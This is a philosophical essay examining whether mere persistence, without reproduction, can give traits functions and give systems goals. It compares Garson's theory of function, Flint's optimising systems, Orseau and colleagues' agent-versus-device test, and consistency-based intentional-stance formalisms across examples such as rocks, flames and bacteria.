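Ueltzhöffer mainly aims to combine Still's result with dissipative adaptation. The two seem to conflict, because England's equation can favour outcomes that dissipated a lot of work, whereas prediction reduces waste. Ueltzhöffer answers that an efficient structure still releases energy that would otherwise have stayed stored, so the second law favours it over no structure.

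He then imagines a series of structures, each living off energy differences that earlier ones created. The Sun burns hydrogen and gives off light, and life on Earth feeds on the difference between that light and the cold night sky. The differences shrink at each level, but the work of maintaining a structure may not. Only very efficient structures could survive at later levels, and he expects these to be the ones that predict.

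This is a verbal argument, and some of its steps are guesses. Ueltzhöffer calls it only conceivable that maintenance takes more energy at later levels. He reports no simulation but describes what one would need: an energy source that is easier to exploit by anticipating its changes, matter that can form many complicated structures, and barely enough energy to maintain them. Such conditions would only remove structures that predict badly, so if none that predict well formed by chance, the energy would go unused.

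## From persistence to functions and goals

"Purpose" can refer to a thing's history, which explains why it is there, or to its behaviour, such as how it responds to disturbances. A heart too deformed to pump blood still has the function of pumping blood because of its history. A ball in a bowl keeps rolling back to the bottom, but that is not what the ball is for. A bacterium that came together by an astronomically unlikely accident would swim towards sugar like any other, although no earlier bacterium had passed on the ability to swim.

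Differences in persistence might provide the kind of history that gives a trait a function. They might also leave behind things that behave as though they had goals.

### Functions without copying

According to the selected effects theory, the function of a trait is whatever natural selection favoured it for. This explains why breathing is a function of noses and holding up glasses is not. It also explains how a function can account for a trait's existence, as when biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Finally, it explains malfunction, since a heart that stops working still has the function of pumping blood because hearts were selected for doing so.

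In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, the philosopher Garson (2016) argues that none of this depends on copying. He defines a trait's function as the activity that made it reproduce more, or simply last longer, than the alternatives in a population. His main example is the synapse, a connection between a nerve cell and another cell. In a newborn rat, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre. These connections compete, and after two weeks only one is left. Synapses have no offspring, but Garson thinks the surviving synapse acquires a new function, which is to do whatever let it outlast the others.

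Experiments on kittens in the 1960s support the idea of competition. If a newborn kitten cannot see with one eye for a few months, most cells in its visual cortex stop responding to that eye, but if it can see with neither eye, most cells remain responsive to both. Disuse alone therefore doesn't explain the loss, which happens because connections from the working eye displace the others.

The philosopher Brandon Conley replies that the older theory can already explain the functions of synapses. The brain's mechanism for pruning synapses evolved by natural selection, and the synapses it keeps can derive their functions from that mechanism. Garson considers this indirect explanation unnecessary. Still, synapses compete only because brains evolved in animals that reproduce, so the example doesn't show that persistence could create functions in matter that was never alive.

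### The rocks on the beach

Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, imagines a beach where waves turn soft rocks to sand sooner than hard ones. Nobody would say that a rock's hardness is for resisting the waves. She thinks it would make sense to say this if hard rocks had more offspring than soft ones and passed on their hardness. Garson's definition seems to give hardness a function even without offspring, and this example became the standard objection to his theory.

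Garson first replied that selection takes place in a population, whose members affect one another's chances. Rocks scattered on a beach erode independently, so they are not a population. The philosopher Karen Neander then suggested, as a counterexample, a pile of rocks that grind against each other in the waves. Garson answered that each member of a population must affect many others, not just its neighbours. In a pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, a score of 0.4. Synapses competing for one muscle fibre score close to 1. Critics responded that rocks colliding at random in a rockfall or a rock tumbler would also score highly.

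In 2024 Garson accepted that his earlier reply had failed, and added a condition. The members of a population must affect one another by using a shared resource, as two mice do when they run for the same piece of food. Tumbling rocks don't meet this condition, because they damage each other without using anything up.

This excludes the rocks, but it seems to admit candle flames, which Garson lists with hurricanes among the things that have no functions of this kind. Two candles under one glass jar use the same oxygen, and the taller one usually goes out first because hot, spent gas collects at the top. By the new definition, drawing in air from low down would be a function of the shorter candle's flame.

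The condition also excludes some clear cases of selection. Lewontin's two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, so neither affects the other's supply. Under this condition, whatever makes one strain divide faster would have no function. Nor would a trait that prevented fatal accidents in Doolittle's collection of individuals that never compete. Roloff (2023) had already argued in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks* that the generalised theory lacks a workable notion of a population.

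Bourrat prefers to accept that rocks have functions and treat them as an uninteresting case. This is simpler, but if the function of a rock's hardness is to resist waves, then a rock that crumbles early has malfunctioned, and geologists don't think of rocks that way. Even if hardness has a function, that doesn't make the rock behave as though it had a goal.

### Whether a goal predicts better

Dennett contrasts the intentional stance, which predicts behaviour from goals and beliefs, with the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics and the thing's composition. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between the two into a calculation. They start with even odds that a system is a device, which responds to its inputs by fixed rules, or an agent, which acts to reach a goal. If $D$ is the probability that the device descriptions as a group give to the observed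 behaviour, and $A$ is the probability that the agent descriptions give to it, then

$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{A}{A+D}.$$

A group of descriptions that fits almost any behaviour spreads its probability thinly, so it gives the observed behaviour less probability than a group that concentrates on that behaviour.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. They compared describing the triangle as a device that chooses each move from its last move and whatever is in front of it with describing it as an agent that heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the comparison favoured the device description by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the comparison favoured the agent description by about 900 to one.

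The agent description could win even when the behaviour was inefficient. The triangle once took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, and the agent description won by almost 100,000 to one, because a few simple reactions would rarely have produced that route. When the triangle changed its target halfway, the agent description won only if the calculation allowed for changes of goal. When it followed a wall, the device description won easily. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts that path just as well as a goal of avoiding walls does.

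These results depend on which rules and goals the researchers included, and there were only four goals. Still, this method comes closest to testing whether a system is goal-describable. Orseau and colleagues apply the same reasoning informally to familiar cases. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's curved path better than a wish to reach the ground does. A thermostat is a borderline case. A neural network that plays the board game Go may only react to the current position, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its internal settings.

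### Returning to a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) considers how a system responds to disturbances rather than how best to predict it. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone changes the guess while the program is running, it still reaches the same answer.

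A ball in a valley is an optimising system, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. A rock on a beach tends to stay intact, but it doesn't qualify, because it doesn't move towards that state from a wider range of states, and a piece that breaks off doesn't grow back. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

Flint accepts this result because he treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A barrier on the slope stops the ball, whereas a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over the barrier. The robot is also easy to retarget. Changing a few of its memory cells could make it take the ball somewhere else, but redirecting a rolling ball requires reshaping the valley. A tree is in between, because giving it leaves of a different shape would mean changing the genes in all its cells.

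These differences of degree matter more than the yes-or-no definition. Flint acknowledges that his optimising systems are very close to dynamical systems with attractors (states in which a system tends to settle). A pendulum that friction brings to rest is one such system.

### Consistent goals and beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume the observer knows exactly how a machine works. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent receives signals about a world it cannot see directly and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. To interpret a machine as solving one, the observer has to assign each of the machine's internal states a set of probabilities about the hidden world. These probabilities must update by Bayes's rule with each signal, and the machine's output must always be the best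 action given them.

One of Biehl and Virgo's machines stores a single number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.5, signal 1 raises it to 0.648 and signal 2 lowers it to 0.12. If signal 2 comes again, the number falls to about 0.105. The machine performs action 1 when the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. An observer can interpret the number as the probability that a hidden world is in the first of two states. In the decision problem that Biehl and Virgo match to the machine, Bayes's rule gives exactly these changes, and the best action switches at 0.1188.

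Biehl and Virgo require the machine's beliefs to be consistent, but the beliefs don't have to be true, and neither the hidden world nor the rewards have to exist. A machine can therefore reason perfectly about surroundings it isn't in. They contrast this with the literature on Friston's free energy principle, where researchers usually derive a system's model from its actual surroundings.

Consistency alone is very easy to achieve. Any machine that follows fixed rules, even a broken clock, can be interpreted as having perfect beliefs and always acting optimally. We only have to imagine a hidden world that is always in the same state as the machine and rewards it for doing what it would have done anyway.

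In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove a similar result from observable behaviour alone. In their framework, the goal is always to make some event happen at least once. If the event will happen whatever the system does, any behaviour is optimal, so every system has at least a trivial goal.

A stricter condition is that the system's behaviour must be the only optimal behaviour for some goal. McGregor and colleagues show that all deterministic systems meet this condition and no others do. A deterministic system always responds in the same way to the same history. A system that tosses a coin between two actions doesn't qualify, because if tossing the coin is optimal, so is always choosing one of the actions. If memory is limited, however, a coin-tossing system can meet the condition. Suppose a driver needs the second of two identical exits but cannot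 remember whether she has passed the first. She will fail if she always turns off or never does. Her best strategy is to toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds one time in four.

The beliefs in such interpretations can also differ from what a sensible observer would believe. Suppose a prize is in box A with a probability of 60 per cent and otherwise in box B. A system succeeds if it opens the right box, but it gets no signal when it does. It should open A and then B. After opening A, it acts as if the prize were certainly in B, because its next choice matters only if the first one failed. An observer would still give B a probability of only 40 per cent. The system's "belief" therefore summarises its behaviour and needn't correspond to anything stored inside it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the mathematical companion to this work, likewise doesn't refer to a system's internal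 state.

### Seven systems compared

The table applies these definitions to seven systems. Flint discusses a rock, a ball in a valley and a tree. The other entries are judgements about how each definition would apply.

| System | Function (Garson, 2024) | Optimising system (Flint) | Some consistent goal (McGregor and colleagues) | Goal predicts better than mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz grain | No | No | Yes, trivially | No |
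| Ball in a bowl | No | Yes, weakly | Yes, trivially | No |
| Flame | Perhaps, if flames compete for air | Yes, weakly | Yes, trivially | No |
| Hurricane | Perhaps, if storms compete for warm water | Yes, weakly | Yes, trivially | No |
| Kondepudi's beads | Perhaps, if trees compete for beads | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Aspen grove | Yes, for its parts | Yes, strongly | Yes | Somewhat |
| Bacterium | Yes, for its parts | Yes, strongly | Yes | Yes, for its behaviour as a whole |

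The beads are the hardest case. We can predict quite a lot about them by assuming they have a goal, but we may be able to predict just as much by assuming only a tendency towards lower electrical resistance. Nobody has compared the two descriptions as Orseau and colleagues did with the triangle.

Even the bacterium is a less clear case than it looks, because many bacteria find food with a rule hardly longer than a thermostat's. They swim straight ahead while conditions improve and turn at random more often when they get worse. Assigning a bacterium a goal is useful because of everything else it does. *E. coli* switches to another sugar when its preferred one runs out, makes protective proteins when it gets too hot, and repairs its DNA. "It keeps itself alive and growing" summarises all these responses, although it leaves out the details.

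### Ashby's claim

In *Principles of the Self-Organizing System* (1962), W. Ross Ashby made the strong claim that every isolated system that follows fixed, deterministic laws will develop organisms adapted to their environments. Such a system leaves most of its possible states and settles into a few. Ashby regarded this as selection, and reasoned that whatever remains must be able to withstand the laws that destroyed everything else.

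He illustrated the idea with a computer full of random digits. The computer repeatedly multiplies two digits and replaces the first of them with the last digit of their product. Since a product is odd only if both digits are odd, the odd digits die out quickly. If half the digits are odd at first, and each round multiplies every digit by a random partner, the odd share falls to a quarter, then a sixteenth, then less than half a per cent. Eventually only zeros are left, because anything multiplied by zero is zero.

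The zeros are adapted to their world, but they multiply as well as persist, because they turn other digits into zeros, much as prions convert normal proteins. They also don't respond to anything. Ashby's example shows that fixed laws can favour some forms over others, but this falls well short of producing anything like an organism.

To get from persistence to goals, one needs a longer argument:

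1. Things that last accumulate.
2. Correcting disturbances helps things last.
3. Things that correct disturbances arise often enough for persistence to keep them.
4. A thing that corrects a broad range of disturbances is goal-describable.

The first premise is the safest if it means only that lasting things become more common than expected from their rate of formation alone, because that follows arithmetically from production rates and lifetimes. The other three premises need more support.

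### Hardness or correction

All else equal, correction helps a thing last, but a thing can also last by being hard to damage. Suppose 100 disturbances a year strike each of three objects. One disturbance in ten destroys the first, a soft object that cannot repair itself, so it lasts about five weeks on average. The second is just as soft but repairs 99 per cent of otherwise fatal damage, which lowers its rate of fatal damage from 10 per year to 0.1. But its repair machinery also fails fatally at a rate of 0.5 per year, so the total rate is 0.6 and the object lasts about 20 months on average. The third is a hard object with no repair machinery. One disturbance in 10,000 destroys it, so it lasts a century on average.

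Repair also requires energy and stops when the supply runs out. Some crystals of the mineral zircon have lasted more than four billion years, longer than any individual organism, without repairing themselves.

In *Defining and finding lifelike entities with a lazy filter*, Martinez-Saito (2025) argues that persisting is trivial in a static world but requires mechanisms to counteract destructive influences in a changing one. This is too strong, because quartz grains last for ages in the surf without any such mechanism. He proposes measuring how lifelike something is by multiplying its complexity by its lifespan. That product could also be large for a conglomerate, a rock made of jumbled pebbles, which is complicated and durable but does nothing to counteract damage.

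His argument works better for things that cannot persist just by resisting change, such as a flame, a hurricane or a cell, which all need a constant flow of energy and material. Hardness also protects against only some dangers. A quartz grain cannot move away from hydrofluoric acid, as a bacterium can from some harmful chemicals. The second premise is therefore plausible for things that persist through turnover, but much weaker for things with static stability.

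### Where correctors would come from

Persistence can preserve a corrector only after some other process has produced it. If a corrector needs five features that arise by chance, as in the earlier calculation, a new corrector appears about every 2.7 million years. Correctors would have to last that long for an average of one to exist at any time.

Defenders of the argument can reply that simple correctors arise much more easily. A candle flame straightens after a draught, and Kondepudi's trees re-form, though nobody designed them to. Ordinary matter with a supply of energy seems to produce this behaviour readily. But each of these systems corrects only a few kinds of disturbance, and the fourth premise requires correcting a broad range of them.

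A simple corrector might add further abilities while it lasts. The accumulation models allow this, but without copying it works only if improvements arrive almost as fast as individuals perish. Each further ability may also help less than the last. Suppose the most common kind of fatal disturbance strikes once a year on average, the next kind half as often, the next a quarter as often, and so on. Suppose a separate mechanism corrects each kind, and each mechanism adds 0.05 per year to the hazard because it can go fatally wrong. The fifth kind strikes about 0.06 times a year, so correcting it slightly lowers the total hazard. The sixth strikes about 0.03 times a year, so a mechanism to correct it would add more hazard than it removes, and persistence favours stopping at five.

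A single mechanism that handled many kinds of disturbance would avoid this limit. Brains do this to some extent, since the same rat can learn to get around an obstacle or avoid a poison. Such a mechanism would also be the best evidence of a goal, because one goal would predict many different responses. But it is probably the hardest kind of corrector to find by chance. All the clear examples belong to lineages that reproduced for a very long time, and reproduction removes the difficulty with the third premise by giving each partial success many chances to improve.

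### How broad correction has to be

The fourth premise is easy to satisfy if being goal-describable requires very little. A ball in a bowl is an optimising system under Flint's yes-or-no definition, and everything has a goal under McGregor and colleagues' weakest condition. If either definition were enough, the argument would be sound but pointless, because a ball rolls downhill without any history of selection.

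Under the stricter test of whether a goal predicts better than a mechanism, the fourth premise becomes informative and is probably true. But the third premise then has to account for correctors with many different responses, and the argument is weakest there. Someone who uses flames as the example for the third premise and bacteria for the fourth is applying a different standard to each.

The best reply is that goals come in degrees. Flint's robustness and Orseau and colleagues' probability both allow for intermediate cases, and a process that produced only systems that weakly correct for disturbances would still do something a sieve for pebbles cannot. This is a fair defence of a modest conclusion, but it gives no reason to expect the intermediate cases to develop into stronger ones, because a flame that recovers from draughts leaves nothing behind from which a better flame could start.

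Measuring breadth would also require disturbing a system in ways it doesn't normally encounter. A system that has lasted through one kind of disturbance may have a general ability to recover, or it may be suited only to that one. The scrambling test can help show whether the system's persistence depends on information about its surroundings, but it doesn't measure how many kinds of disturbance the system can handle.

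### Whether the goal would be anything but lasting

If persistence did produce strong correctors, their goals would probably be more specific than lasting. A corrector reacts to something it can detect, such as heat or an electric current, and it cannot detect its own future lifespan. Suppose a population of correctors has lasted because each member keeps itself at 20 °C, and the surroundings then change so that 20 °C becomes dangerous. The correctors would go on keeping themselves at 20 °C until they perished. We would therefore predict their behavior better by assuming that their goal is to stay at 20 °C than by assuming that it is to last. Evolved organisms make the same kind of mistake, as when moths circle a lamp.

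Persistence would therefore favour goals that have usually gone together with lasting. Natural selection can favour goals that harm the individual, as when Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die, because their offspring inherit the tendency. Among things that cannot reproduce, any tendency to give up one's own existence for something else would disappear along with whatever had it. Harmless extra goals could survive, but only by luck. If a corrector also happened to stack pebbles without harming itself, it would last only as long as the others, so pebble-stacking would not spread.

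Goals that are easy to change might even be a liability. Flint points out that changing the sign of a calculation in his robot's program could make it push the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. A similarly small accident could make a corrector with such a program work against its own survival. Small accidents are much less likely to reverse the correct target if it is part of the thing's whole structure, as it is in a tree. Being able to change goals can help when conditions change, as when a rat learns to look for a new kind of food. But a filter for persistence would favour this flexibility only if conditions changed often enough and the benefit outweighed the risk of adopting a fatal goal.
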